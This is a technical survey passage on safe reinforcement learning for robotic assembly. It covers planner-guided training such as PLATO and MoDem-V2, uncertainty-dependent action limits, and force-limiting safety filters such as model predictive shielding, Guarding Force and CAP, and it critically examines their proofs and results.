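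The most recent version, *CACTO-BIC* (Alboni, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026), scored about as well on the task objective as PPO, a standard algorithm without a supervisor, in 7 to 30% of the training time. Contact remains the obstacle because the optimiser needs dynamics that change smoothly, which a walking robot doesn't have and a robot inserting a peg into a hole wouldn't have either. For a four-legged robot, the researchers had the optimiser plan with a simplified model and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to control the legs.

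In *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) build the supervisor's guidance into the reward. During training in simulation, a predictive controller plans ahead for each of 4,096 humanoid robots, and the policy earns reward for matching the plan. When the reward covered only the next step of the plan, the policy's error in forward speed was 0.190, worse than the 0.161 of a policy with no guidance. When the reward covered the whole plan, with less weight on the more distant steps, the error fell to 0.128. Unlike in guided-DDPG, the guidance does not fade during training.

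Unlike the optimiser in guided-DDPG, this supervisor plans the contact forces as well as the motion, within limits that keep the feet from slipping or tipping. Running without the supervisor after training, the policy kept to one of the tipping limits 91.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the unguided policy. These figures cover only the forces under a humanoid's feet after training, but they suggest that a learner can pick up something about force from advice if the supervisor's plan includes force.

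## What happens when the planner, not the learner, runs every training trial?

Guided-DDPG ran an untrained actor on the arm from the first round of training. In a stricter arrangement, a planner chooses every action during training, and the policy learns only from what the planner did. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a planner in this role an expert actor. The two fullest studies of this arrangement come from outside assembly. One simulated small flying robots, and the other had a robot arm stir and scoop.

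Training a network can be useful even when the planner can already do the task. According to the survey, a network's computing time usually has a tight upper limit, whereas an optimiser may take too long and, on many nonlinear problems, may return no usable action at all. The planner may also rely on measurements available only in the training laboratory.

### How PLATO picks an action

The obvious method is to record model predictive control (MPC) doing the task and train a network to copy the recording. The network then drifts into states that were not recorded, as in guided policy search. If MPC always lowers a peg directly over its hole, a network that arrives 1 mm to the side has no example to follow.

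Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, deal with this by pulling the planner some of the way towards the learner's behavior. At each time step, the planner solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; J_t(\pi) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where $J_t$ is the predicted cost of the rest of the task, $\pi_\theta$ the learner's policy and $D_{KL}$ the divergence between the two distributions over actions. Training goes like this:

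1. The robot carries out an action from the solution to this problem.
2. MPC solves the problem again without the $\lambda$ term. The robot does not carry out this second action. The algorithm stores it, together with the robot's sensor readings, as the right answer for that moment.
3. After a batch of flying, the network trains on all the stored answers, and the next batch begins with the updated network.

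The robot therefore visits places where the learner's habits would take it, while the network always learns what plain MPC would do there.

A one-dimensional case shows what $\lambda$ trades off. Suppose the best action is $a^*$, the learner would choose $a_\theta$, and the cost rises as $\tfrac{h}{2}(a-a^*)^2$ when the action departs from the best one. If the learner's actions have variance $\sigma^2$, the planner settles on

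$$a = \frac{h\,a^* + \kappa\,a_\theta}{h+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \lambda/\sigma^2 .$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the result in open space, where a poor action does little harm ($h = 0.1$), is 91% of the way to the learner's action. Close to an obstacle, where a poor action does much more harm ($h = 20$), it is 5% of the way. The learner therefore has more influence where its mistakes do less harm. The blended action in UniBYD, described earlier, does not adjust for this, because its weight depends only on how far training has progressed.

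With $\lambda$ at zero, the method is ordinary imitation of MPC. With a very large $\lambda$, the planner does whatever the learner would do, and the method becomes a version of DAgger, an older imitation algorithm that runs the learner itself and afterwards asks the expert what the learner should have done. Kahn and colleagues started with $\lambda = 0$ and raised it until the flights began to score worse on the cost function. They found that a fairly broad range of values worked.

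Copying also depends on the planner producing consistent demonstrations. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?*, studied planners that search by growing a tree of random motions. These planners find paths efficiently, but their demonstrations vary so much that they make poor training data. A simple network trained on two different motions for the same situation will tend to average them, so if one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the averaged motion hits the obstacle.

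### What the bound promises

Kahn and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the finished learner can do than MPC. Let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Their proof arrives at

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi^*) + \delta T\sqrt{\varepsilon_{copy}} + \delta T(T+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon_{copy}\,\varepsilon_{gap}} .$$

Here $\pi^*$ is plain MPC, $\varepsilon_{copy}$ bounds how far the learner's actions differ from plain MPC's on the training data, and $\varepsilon_{gap}$ bounds how far the planner that drives the robot differs from the learner. The factor $\delta$ is the most that one action by the learner can add to the total cost if plain MPC takes over immediately afterwards.

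The last term grows with the square of the trial's length. For a ten-second insertion at 15 actions a second, $T$ is 150 and $T(T+1)$ is 22,650. A larger $\lambda$ makes $\varepsilon_{gap}$ smaller, and if $\varepsilon_{gap}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, the whole excess grows only in proportion to $T$. DAgger's bound also grows in proportion to $T$, but DAgger has to run the learner to get it. The bound for ordinary copying grows with $T^2$.

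The proof has a weak step in its last term, where it applies the copying error from the planner's states to states that the planner may never have visited. Without that step, the term becomes $\delta T(T+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon_{gap}}$. It still grows only linearly in $T$ for the same choice of $\lambda$, but better copying no longer reduces it.

A more practical difficulty is that adjusting $\lambda$ to meet the bound's requirement makes training less safe. The bound requires the planner to stay close to the learner in every state, including those where the learner is about to crash. In practice, the rule for choosing $\lambda$ stops adjusting it as soon as the flying gets worse, when the planner may still not be close enough to the learner.

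For assembly, $\delta$ may be the bigger problem. It stays small if the planner can quickly undo a mistake, as MPC often can when an aircraft drifts off course. But a wedged peg may take many steps to free, and the planner can't undo a cracked housing. In the worst case $\delta$ grows in proportion to $T$, and Kahn and colleagues concede that their method then has no advantage over ordinary copying.

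### Crashes in the simulated flights

Kahn and colleagues ran their tests on a simulated quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. It flew at 6 metres per second through a canyon that turned by up to 45 degrees every half metre, and at 2 metres per second through a forest of cylinders. The network received either 30 laser distance readings or a tiny camera image. They trained ten policies with each method in rounds of two minutes' flying. After each round, they tested every policy 20 times.

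Training with PLATO caused fewer than one crash per round on average, about the same as when MPC alone flew the aircraft. DAgger crashed much more often once the learner did more of the flying. A carefully chosen handover schedule reduced those crashes but didn't help when the surroundings changed. In one test, the aircraft moved from a canyon to a forest halfway through training. The methods that let the learner fly crashed many times because it had not trained around trees, while PLATO still averaged fewer than one crash. In assembly, the equivalent would be introducing a new type of connector partway through training.

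PLATO's safer training produced policies that improved faster than those trained by the other methods and ended up as good or better, measured by average flying time before a crash. Some versions of DAgger came close in the end, but they learned more slowly and crashed more during training.

Fewer than one crash per round could still mean nearly 30 crashes an hour if the average is just below one. Few workshops would accept that from a robot holding real parts. The planner causes these crashes, except for any caused by the $\lambda$ term.

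The planner's task was also easier than it would be in assembly. The planner used a standard model of quadrotor flight and the aircraft's true state, and its cost function penalized coming within a set distance of any obstacle. A peg has to touch the socket, so an assembly planner would have to predict how hard the contact will be, and the fitted models in guided policy search got that prediction wrong. Kahn and colleagues left tests on real robots to later work.

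### Action limits that depend on model uncertainty

Kuo, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Contact-safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, start without a model of how the arm moves. The planner is the policy, with no separate policy network, and it plans with a partly trained model that the algorithm refits after every trial. The model is an approximate Gaussian process, so each prediction comes with a variance, which is large where the arm has little experience.

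The planner may choose any action between a lower limit $a_{min}$ and an upper limit $a_{max}$, where an action is an acceleration of the joints. Kuo and colleagues replace these fixed limits with

$$K_s\,a_{min} - K_t \;\le\; a \;\le\; K_s\,a_{max} - K_t .$$

The factor $K_s$ shrinks the permitted range when the model is uncertain:

$$K_s = (1-\beta_s)\,e^{-\alpha_s U} + \beta_s ,$$

where $U$ is the size of the variance in the arm's predicted position. A certain model gives $K_s = 1$ and the full range. As uncertainty grows, $K_s$ falls towards a floor $\beta_s$, which ensures that the arm can always move a little. The constant $\alpha_s$ sets how sensitive the limits are.

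Small actions alone would be dangerous, because an arm that is already moving fast also needs a large action to stop. The second function therefore shifts the whole range against the direction of motion:

$$K_t = \big(1-e^{-\alpha_t U}\big)\,\gamma_t\,v ,$$

where $v$ is the joint's velocity and $\gamma_t$ sets how strongly the shift depends on it. With a certain model or a joint at rest, the shift is zero.

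The experiments used limits of $\pm 0.2$, with $\beta_s = 0.3$ and $\gamma_t = 0.2$. When the model is very uncertain, shrinking alone leaves a range of $\pm 0.06$. If the joint is turning at 0.5 radians per second, the range also shifts down by 0.1, to between −0.16 and −0.04. Every action the planner can choose then slows the joint, and it can brake almost three times as hard as with shrinking alone. The arm therefore enters unfamiliar regions slowly, which reduces the force of any collision.

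### Mixing and scooping

In simulation, a two-joint arm used a stick with a force sensor to stir a bowl holding 9 kg of loose particles. The stick had to follow a circle that avoided the side of the bowl, so any hard contact was a mistake. Learning took 12 trials of ten seconds each. The cost function measured only how well the stick followed the circle, with no penalty for force or large actions, so any reduction in force had to come from the limits.

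Kuo and colleagues tested three sensitivities for shrinking and three for shifting, running each of the nine combinations 20 times. They compared the average of the highest few percent of the force readings. With shrinking and shifting both at the middle sensitivity, this average was much lower than with fixed limits, and the arm still learned the task within eight trials, about as fast as without protection.

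Both functions were necessary. With shifting alone, the arm entered new areas slowly but still pressed hard on the bowl. Touching the edge stopped the arm, which removed the shift and gave the planner back its full range of actions. With shrinking alone, the arm picked up speed and then couldn't brake before it hit something.

At the highest sensitivity for shrinking, the arm never learned the task, whatever the setting for shifting. The useful range of sensitivities may be narrow. The middle setting was $\alpha_s = e^6$, about 400, and the highest was $\alpha_s = e^9$, about 8,100. If one joint accounts for most of the uncertainty, the adjustable part of the range halves when that joint's predicted angle is uncertain by roughly 2.4 degrees at the middle setting, and by only half a degree at the highest. Half a degree moves the tip of this 65 cm arm by about 6 mm. Insertion involves clearances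 well below a millimetre, so the limits would have to react to much smaller errors without stopping the learning. It may help that a slow movement over a few centimetres is easier to model than stirring.

Kuo and colleagues also tested a cruder rule that relaxed the limits as the total amount of data grew, wherever the data came from. It lowered the average force too, but hard contacts remained more likely late in training, when the rule had relaxed the limits everywhere, including in places the arm had never been.

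A real two-joint arm stirred cut drinking straws in a metal bowl for 15 trials. The protected version learned at a similar speed to the unprotected one, with lower joint torques. A four-joint arm then learned to scoop straws from one bowl into another. Both versions scooped successfully at least six times within 40 trials, and the protected one scattered far fewer straws. The number of spilled straws is a rough measure, but it shows that the protection affected the surroundings as well as the motors.

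The limits could be added to an assembly planner without changing its task cost, and they act before a hard contact instead of penalising it afterwards. But they restrict acceleration, not force, so a stiff arm can still move slowly into a socket and press hard. Kuo and colleagues add that limits centred on zero need some compensation when a task needs constant effort, such as holding a weight, and that cautious exploration could slow learning in a larger workspace. They advise starting with limits that are too cautious and then relaxing them, and Kahn and colleagues' rule for $\lambda$ also starts with a cautious value.

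### When the planner is the dangerous part

A planner with a poor learned model can be worse than a half-trained policy. *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) builds on MoDem, an existing algorithm that plans with a world model, meaning networks that predict how an action will change the scene and how much reward will follow. The model was first trained on a few human demonstrations. When MoDem controlled a real arm pushing a block up a slope, the arm pressed hard enough to trigger a safety fault within two exploration trials, although the robot already had fixed limits on speed, acceleration and torque.

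This happened because a planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best prediction. The model had been trained only on actions close to the demonstrations, so its predictions for other actions were little better than guesses, and the planner chose the actions with the most optimistic guesses.

Lancaster and colleagues made three changes. The planner samples its candidates from policies instead of from the whole range of actions. A policy copied from ten demonstrations acts at first, and the planner gradually takes over as its model improves. Several critics score each plan, and disagreement among them lowers its score. Moving from the policy to the planner reverses the order in PLATO, where the planner is reliable from the start.

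In simulation, a violation meant that the robot exceeded its torque limits or pressed with more than 100 N. MoDem-V2 committed far fewer violations than MoDem and learned at least as fast. However, sampling near the copied policy or adding critics, when used alone, caused more violations than the original algorithm in a task that involved picking a juice container out of a bin. The real arm learned each of four tasks with about two hours of data or less, but these were pushing, picking and turning a bottle in the hand, not assembly. The 100 N limit used in simulation is also far above what a small connector can take.

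The errors can also compound. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) explains that the planner's actions supply the data that train the actor and the critic, which then propose and score the planner's next actions. An overrated action can therefore change what the robot experiences next. The paper's method lowers the score when the critics disagree. This penalty was one of three changes that together helped a real arm, trained entirely in simulation, fit a wrench over a nut more often than it did with an earlier method.

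This kind of penalty protects less than Kuo and colleagues' limits do. It only changes the ranking of plans, so if every candidate plan is uncertain, the planner still carries out one of them at full strength.

### Planners that collect insertion data

Two studies from 2026 apply this approach to insertion. In *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models*, Hansen, Akinola and colleagues (2026) used a planner with a world model to collect all the training data, on 100 pairs of parts in simulation. With a separate model for each pair, the robot completed 79.8% of insertions after 2 million steps of experience per pair. AutoMate, an earlier system that learns without a planner, completed 70.3% after 50 million steps per pair. A single model trained on 90 of the pairs succeeded in 56% of attempts with the other ten.

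These results measure success and data use, not damage. The reward depends on distance to the goal, similarity to a few demonstrations and task completion, and it falls if the simulated parts overlap. It has no term for contact force, and the model receives no force readings. Hansen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran the planner on a real UR5e arm, which had to pick up and insert a peg, and screw a leg into a table. They first trained the world model on 100,000 simulated trials per task, many with deliberate mistakes. The planner then ran the real trials. After every 20 trials, the algorithm refitted only the part of the model that predicts movement, and left unchanged the part, trained in simulation, that rates how good each state is. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the robot typically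 scored about twice as high as with the other methods.

In a simulated version of the peg task, the full method, which included deliberate mistakes in the training data, succeeded 90% of the time. With the same amount of data from an expert alone, success fell to 10%, because the planner also considers bad actions and the model had not been trained on their results. The roughest part of learning took place in simulation, where it could do no damage.

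It is less clear how gentle the real trials were, because Levy and colleagues compared success and speed, not contact force. The planner worked from cameras and joint positions and chose a new action only five times a second. A brief collision can begin and end between two choices, so protection against the impact itself has to come from something faster.

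## How can a supervisor change an action before it causes too much force?

A safety filter checks each action before the arm carries it out, so it can stop a bad one in the first trial, unlike the advice in guided-DDPG. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) lists a filter's usual parts: a monitor that estimates how close an action comes to breaking a limit, a fallback policy, and a rule for when to step in.

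The filter can replace a rejected action with one from the fallback policy, or it can change the action just enough to make it acceptable, which is called projection. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared both methods with masking, which limits the policy to acceptable actions. Replacement worked best on average for balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor, and learning improved when the policy was also penalized for each intervention. All three methods are provably safe only if the model covers every relevant way the real system might behave. In assembly, that includes how the parts touch, which is usually what the robot has the least information about.

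### Switching to a backup plan

Model predictive shielding is a form of replacement. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes a check that runs before every step:

1. The filter simulates one step of the learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates a backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the backup reaches a state where it can keep the robot safe indefinitely, and breaks no limit on the way, the robot carries out the learned policy's action.
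4. Otherwise the robot takes one step of the backup, and the check starts again.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the backup can bring the robot to safety from its present state, the filter allows the policy's action only when it leads to another state from which the backup works. Otherwise, the robot takes the backup's next step, which also leads to such a state. The robot therefore always has a way to safety that the filter has already checked.

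Suppose an arm lowers a peg at 50 mm per second, the backup controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the filter checks 15 times a second. Braking takes 1.25 mm, and the arm covers another 3.3 mm before the next check, so the filter has to take over about 4.6 mm above the rim. This prevents the peg from hitting the rim but also from entering the hole. To allow insertion, the filter would have to simulate contact and predict whether pulling back would free a peg that had started to wedge.

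Bastani assumes the dynamics are known and contain no randomness, and tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole. In trials five times as long as those used in training, the learned policy alone spent almost no time in safe states, but every state was safe when the filter was added.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a backup that aims only for safety can also stop the robot from learning the task. In one of their simulations, a robot had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. The backup pushed it away whenever it approached the first opening, and in most runs the robot still could not get through by the end of training. A backup that lifts the peg whenever contact looks risky could fail in the same way.

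Their remedy is a planner that searches five steps ahead for an action that makes progress, using only states from which the old backup would still work. Over eight tasks with moving obstacles, the filter stepped in about 21 times per trial, compared with 90 for the ordinary version. (These averages come from their results table and match their reported 76% reduction, but their text gives 24.7 and 124.1.) Each plan took 0.4 seconds to compute in unoptimised code, longer than the 67 milliseconds between actions in the peg experiment of Noseworthy and colleagues.

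Both versions need an exact model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) extends the idea to dynamics that the robot learns from data, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

### Solving a small optimisation at each step

A filter doesn't need to replace an action entirely if a slightly gentler version would be safe. Many filters therefore use a control barrier function, which is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. For contact force, the obvious choice is the remaining margin, $F_{max} - F$. If the filter lets the force rise no faster than a rate proportional to this margin, the force can approach the limit but not cross it.

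Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding Force*, treat the surface as a spring of assumed stiffness $K$, plus a correction $\delta$ for everything the spring model gets wrong. The force sensor supplies $\delta$, as the difference between the measured force and the predicted one, and an estimator tracks how fast it changes. For a tool moving into the surface at speed $v$, the condition on one axis is

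$$K v + \dot\delta_{est} + \sigma \;\le\; l\,(F_{max} - F),$$

where $\sigma$ allows for the estimator's error and $l$ sets how fast the force may approach the limit. A small optimisation then finds the joint speeds closest to the requested ones that meet this condition for every component of force and torque.

The experiments used $K = 200$ newtons per metre, $l = 10$ and, in some tests, a force limit of 5 N. With that limit, if the two correction terms are zero, the tool may move at up to 50 mm per second when the force is 4 N, up to 5 mm per second when it is 4.9 N, and not at all when it is 5 N.

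A real UR3e arm pressed on springs and dense sponges, with force limits between 3 and 5 N. The filter kept the force within the limit even though the assumed surface was 11 mm lower than the real one. Without the filter, the compliant controller exceeded the limit.

Springs and sponges are much softer than a socket. At the 50,000 newtons per metre assumed earlier for a stiff arm, a tool moving at 50 mm per second raises the force by 50 N in 20 milliseconds, the interval between readings in these experiments. The correction $\delta$ can't help until a reading has registered the rise. The proof also applies only during contact, starting from a force below the limit, and assumes a known bound on how abruptly $\delta$ can change. It therefore doesn't cover the initial impact. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need separate safety certificates for each mode of contact.

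The derivation of $\sigma$ also contains an error. It relies on the assumption that the estimator's squared error always shrinks at some minimum rate unless a disturbance increases it. This is false when the estimate of $\delta$ is exact and only the estimate of its rate of change is wrong. Using a suitably weighted squared error would repair the argument but change the constants.

Sometimes no action satisfies all the conditions. *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) limits how hard robot fingers squeeze an object, and it avoids this problem by always letting the filter reduce the manipulation force to zero. *ContactRL* (2025), a study of robots touching people, limits the arm's kinetic energy $E$ instead of modelling the contact force. By the spring formula from earlier, the peak force of an impact is $\sqrt{2kE}$, so the safe energy limit still depends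 on the stiffness $k$. To stay under the study's force limit of 50 N, the arm can have up to 1.25 J of kinetic energy if the stiffness is 1,000 N/m, but only 0.025 J if it is 50,000 N/m.

### Clipping to limits computed in closed form

The *Guarding Force* filter needs a model of whatever the arm presses against. *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CAP that uses the calculations of the robot's own controller instead. The software can read an impedance controller's stiffness and position error, so CAP can limit the push without knowing how stiff the socket is.

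They tested it on a simulated Franka arm doing the three FORGE tasks of Noseworthy and colleagues: inserting a peg, meshing a gear and threading a nut. The policy chooses an action between −1 and 1 for each axis, 15 times a second. The controller turns it into a force as follows:

1. It blends the new action with earlier ones, $\tilde a_t = \lambda a_t + (1-\lambda)\tilde a_{t-1}$, with $\lambda$ between 0.025 and 0.1.
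2. It sets a target position $p_{ref} + B\tilde a_t$, where $p_{ref}$ is a reference point on the fixed part and $B$ converts actions into distances.
3. It applies the impedance formula given earlier, with stiffness $K_p$ and damping $K_d$, and cuts off the distance to the target at about 2 cm.
4. A dead zone of width $d$ absorbs part of the result. A command smaller than $d$ produces no force, and a larger one loses $d$ newtons.

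When the filter makes its decision, everything in this calculation except the new action is fixed. As long as the cut-off in step 3 is inactive, the commanded force is a straight-line function of the action,

$$W = c + m a,$$

with offset $c = K_p\big(p_{ref} + B(1-\lambda)\tilde a_{t-1} - p\big) - K_d v$ and slope $m = K_p B \lambda$. The filter turns each physical limit into an interval of permitted actions on this line.

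The force interval starts from the force limit less a safety margin. Forces at right angles combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so each of the three axes may use the remaining budget $\bar F$ divided by $\sqrt 3$. The condition is

$$|c + m a| \;\le\; d + \max\!\big(0,\ \bar F/\sqrt{3} - \eta\big).$$

The dead zone $d$ appears on the right-hand side because the arm never applies that part of the command. The drift allowance $\eta = K_p |v| \Delta t$ accounts for the arm's movement during the 1/15 second before the next action.

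In peg insertion with a force limit of 5 N, subtracting the 0.784 N margin leaves 4.216 N, or 2.43 N per axis. This example assumes an offset of 1 N, a slope of 4 N, a dead zone of 1 N and a drift allowance of 0.2 N. The command can then be at most $1 + 2.43 - 0.2 = 3.23$ N in either direction, so the action must lie between −1.06 and 0.56. A proposed action of 0.9 would command 4.6 N, and the arm would apply 3.6 N. The filter reduces the action to about 0.56, so the arm applies 2.23 N.

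The budget shrinks when the previous force reading exceeded the margin. For example, a reading of 3 N lowers the budget from 4.2 to 3.1 N.

Pushing gently is not enough if the part arrives too fast. In calibration trials, Bagci and colleagues measured how much the force peak at first contact exceeded the modelled push, and divided the excess by the approach speed. They took a value near the top of the range, 201.7 newtons per metre per second for the peg. To keep this excess to 2 N, the peg may touch down at no more than $2.0/201.7$ metres per second, or 9.9 mm per second. Further from the surface, a braking curve allows higher speeds. The speed interval contains the actions for which

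$$|v + \Delta t\, F_{app}/\Lambda| \;\le\; v_{max},$$

where $F_{app}$ is the force after the dead zone and $\Lambda$ the arm's effective mass in that direction.

Near the surface, this interval can be much tighter than the force interval. With the controller's nominal stiffness of 565 N/m, the 0.2 N drift allowance in the example corresponds to a speed of 5.3 mm/s. For an assumed effective mass of 2 kg, the arm may then add only about 0.14 N of push, so the filter would cut the action to 0.03 instead of 0.56. Even an arm at rest against the rim could push with only about 0.3 N. A connector that needs a firm press would probably not go in under this rule, even if the force limit allowed the press.

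The straight-line formula is correct only while the cut-off in step 3 is inactive, so the target-error interval keeps it inactive. At nominal settings, the interval allows the spring part of the controller to pull with up to 11.3 N, so the interval rarely matters at these force limits.

The filter clips the action on each axis to the overlap of the three intervals and the action range from −1 to 1. This takes less than 0.4 milliseconds for 128 simulated robots on a single processor thread, not counting a small calculation of each arm's effective mass.

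### How far the proof reaches

Bagci and colleagues prove that if the intervals overlap on every axis, the total force that the controller model predicts for the moment of decision is at most 4.216 N, whatever action the policy proposes. An action inside the target-error interval keeps the straight-line formula exact, and one inside the force interval keeps the force on each axis within 2.43 N. In one test, a planner trained to look three steps ahead had to look 15 steps ahead, and its success rate with the nut fell from 89.2% to 50.6%, but it never exceeded the force limit.

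The bound covers force but not torque. It also requires an action that satisfies all the limits. When none exists, the filter applies the target-error, speed and force limits in that order, so that the force limit overrides the other two, and then clips the result to the action range. The force bound still holds if this clipping changes nothing and the cut-off stays inactive.

The last clip can leave the force too high because each new action has so little weight in the blend. If earlier actions have built up an offset of 8 N in the worked example, even the lowest action, −1, commands 4 N. After the dead zone, the arm applies 3 N, which is above the 2.43 N allowed. In the evaluations, the last clip changed the action on 1.6 to 6.7% of steps. For the planner inserting a peg under the 5 N limit, it changed 6.2% of actions, which left about nine decisions in a ten-second trial without a proven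 bound.

Model predictive shielding prevents the robot from reaching a state with no acceptable action by always keeping a checked escape available, as long as its model is right. CAP checks only the current action and doesn't prove that an acceptable one will exist at the next step. Bagci and colleagues leave that proof to future work. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise notes that a safety filter needs a feasible correction and a fallback for when the optimisation fails, as well as a correct calculation.

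The proof also doesn't directly cover the force at the wrist. Bagci and colleagues connect the two with the 0.784 N margin, which they derive from measurements. Of this, 0.646 N is the 99th percentile of the amount by which the measured force exceeded the modelled force during slow contact in the calibration trials. Another 0.133 N is the 99th percentile of the reading when the peg touched nothing, and the remaining 0.005 N is extra. The margin makes a violation unlikely but can't exclude one, and a different part or a worn gripper would need a new calibration. The calibration trials also have to include real impacts, which on hardware would put parts at risk before the filter was ready.

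The "measured" force is an exponential moving average that the simulator updates 120 times a second, giving each new reading a weight of one quarter. The filter and the results use only every eighth value. A 20 N blow lasting 25 milliseconds, about as long as the brief collisions described earlier, could therefore be recorded as high as 11.6 N or as low as 2.7 N, depending on when it fell between two samples. Under a 5 N limit, the lower value would count as a safe contact.

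### Results on the peg, gear and nut

Bagci and colleagues attached CAP to two learners. The first is a planner with a world model. It uses depth images from a wrist camera and is similar to the one Hansen and colleagues used for insertion. The second is a model-free policy trained with PPO, without a camera. Each cell in the table gives the safe success rate, in percent, over 640 simulated trials.

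| Method | Peg, 5 N | Peg, 10 N | Gear, 5 N | Gear, 10 N | Nut, 5 N | Nut, 10 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE policy, no filter | 0.3 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| Planner, no filter | 0.6 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Constrained learning, best of three | 25.2 | 77.2 | 8.0 | 50.8 | 0.3 | 68.6 |
| Other safety layers, best setting | 6.1 | 58.3 | 2.2 | 52.7 | 1.1 | 72.0 |
| Model-free policy with CAP | 78.0 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 98.4 | 61.4 | 87.2 |
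| Planner with CAP | 98.1 | 98.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 89.2 | 91.9 |

The FORGE policy finished at least 97.5% of trials in every task, but almost all of them exceeded the 5 N force limit at least once. With CAP, no trial in the table exceeded the limit, so the safe success rate equals the ordinary success rate. The average peak force for the peg was 10.6 N with the unfiltered planner and 1.56 N with CAP.

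For most cells in the table, Bagci and colleagues chose the best version of each policy using the same trials whose results they report. They also tested the planner with CAP on fresh trials after three separate training runs. Under the 5 N limit, safe success averaged 97.6% for the peg, 92.4% for the gear and 89.9% for the nut. No reading exceeded the limit in 1,920 trials of each task. If the trials are independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1 in 640.

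The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Bagci and colleagues ran the FORGE policy once per task and scored the same trials against both limits, so the policy can't have received the right limit both times. Its training penalised force only above a threshold drawn at random between 5 and 10 N. The constrained learners maximised reward while keeping the average excess force within a budget, so they were allowed to exceed the limit. Under the 5 N limit, their budget for the nut was 6.6 newton-seconds per trial, and a learner could stay within that budget and still have a safe success rate of zero.

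Another safety layer, the *Guarding Force* filter, ran on the already trained FORGE policy with no margin below the force limit. For the gear, it raised safe success from 11.6% to 52.7% under the 10 N limit, but safe success was only 1.2% under the 5 N limit. When CAP was also added after training, to a different planner, it achieved 55.3% on the gear under the 5 N limit. CAP's advantage therefore doesn't come only from using it during training, although the two underlying policies differed and CAP had more information about the controller.

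The gear and nut tasks also used rules about rotation alongside the planner. In the gear task, a rule kept the gripper's fingers at least 42 degrees away from the line of neighbouring gears to keep them from hitting the hubs. Under the 5 N limit, this rule changed the rotation command on 59.7% of steps. In the nut task, another rule stopped the robot from using up its wrist rotation before the nut reached the bolt. Someone would have to work out similar rules for each new part.

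### Speed matters more than the proven force limit

Removing the speed interval from the finished planner, while keeping the force interval, cut safe success from 97.6% to 59.1% for the peg and from 93.1% to 35.9% for the gear. Training again without the speed interval did not help. Safe success was 56.0% for the peg and 31.4% for the gear, even though the peg went in 99.2% of the time.

The main proven bound limits the controller's push and does not depend on the speed interval. This bound still applied when about four in ten peg trials exceeded the force limit. The excess came mostly from momentum, which the controller's commanded force does not include. The average peak forces with CAP fit this explanation, since they roughly doubled along with the permitted touchdown speed, from 1.56 N when the limit was 5 N to 3.15 N when it was 10 N.

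Speed also explains why reacting to high force readings failed. Bagci and colleagues tested a simple gate on the unfiltered policies. It let actions through until a force reading came within the margin of the limit, then tried to command zero force until the reading dropped. For the FORGE policy on the nut under the 5 N limit, the gate cut the accumulated excess force from 36.9 to 1.6 newton-seconds. The hard contacts were shorter, but in every task at least 632 of 640 trials still exceeded 5 N. At an approach speed of 50 mm per second, the calibrated slope for the peg gives an impact of up to about 10 N on top of the controller's push, and most of that can arrive before the gate has a reading to react to.

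### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

A filter can protect the parts but still leave the robot unable to do the job reliably. When Bagci and colleagues added CAP to a planner trained without it, no trial exceeded 5 N, but the safe success rate was only 55.3% on the gear and 47.6% on the nut. A planner trained with CAP achieved 93.1% and 89.9%, respectively. Results also varied widely when CAP was added after training, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points on the gear over three training runs.

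A planner trained without the filter predicts the motion that an action of 0.9 would produce, but the filter reduces that action to 0.56. During training with CAP, the algorithm therefore stores each proposed action with the result of the clipped action, so the world model learns what each proposal will do after clipping. In the terms of *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), this treats the filter as part of the environment instead of part of the policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), whose main example is a touchdown game, also uses the same filter during and after training so that its policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections.

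In the evaluations, CAP changed the movement command on 94.6 to 99.4% of steps, so it did not become a rarely used safeguard. In the worked example, proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 0.56, so the learner gains nothing by choosing the smaller one. It can keep proposing commands that are too large and leave the filter to set how hard the arm pushes.

The policies trained with the filter were dangerous without it. When Bagci and colleagues removed CAP from the finished policies, safe success fell to at most 0.9% in every task and at both force limits. The planner trained with CAP at 5 N still inserted the peg in 92.0% of trials, but its accumulated excess force averaged 59.9 newton-seconds, compared with 7.8 for the planner trained without a filter. If a software fault bypassed the filter on a real robot, this policy would apply far more excess force than one trained without a filter.

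The filter was active from the first random actions of training, so its limit on how hard the controller could push also applied during exploration. But the violation counts come from finished policies, and an untrained policy may more often reach situations where no action is acceptable. Constant correction might also limit how well a policy can learn to perform.

### What the filter has to know about the controller

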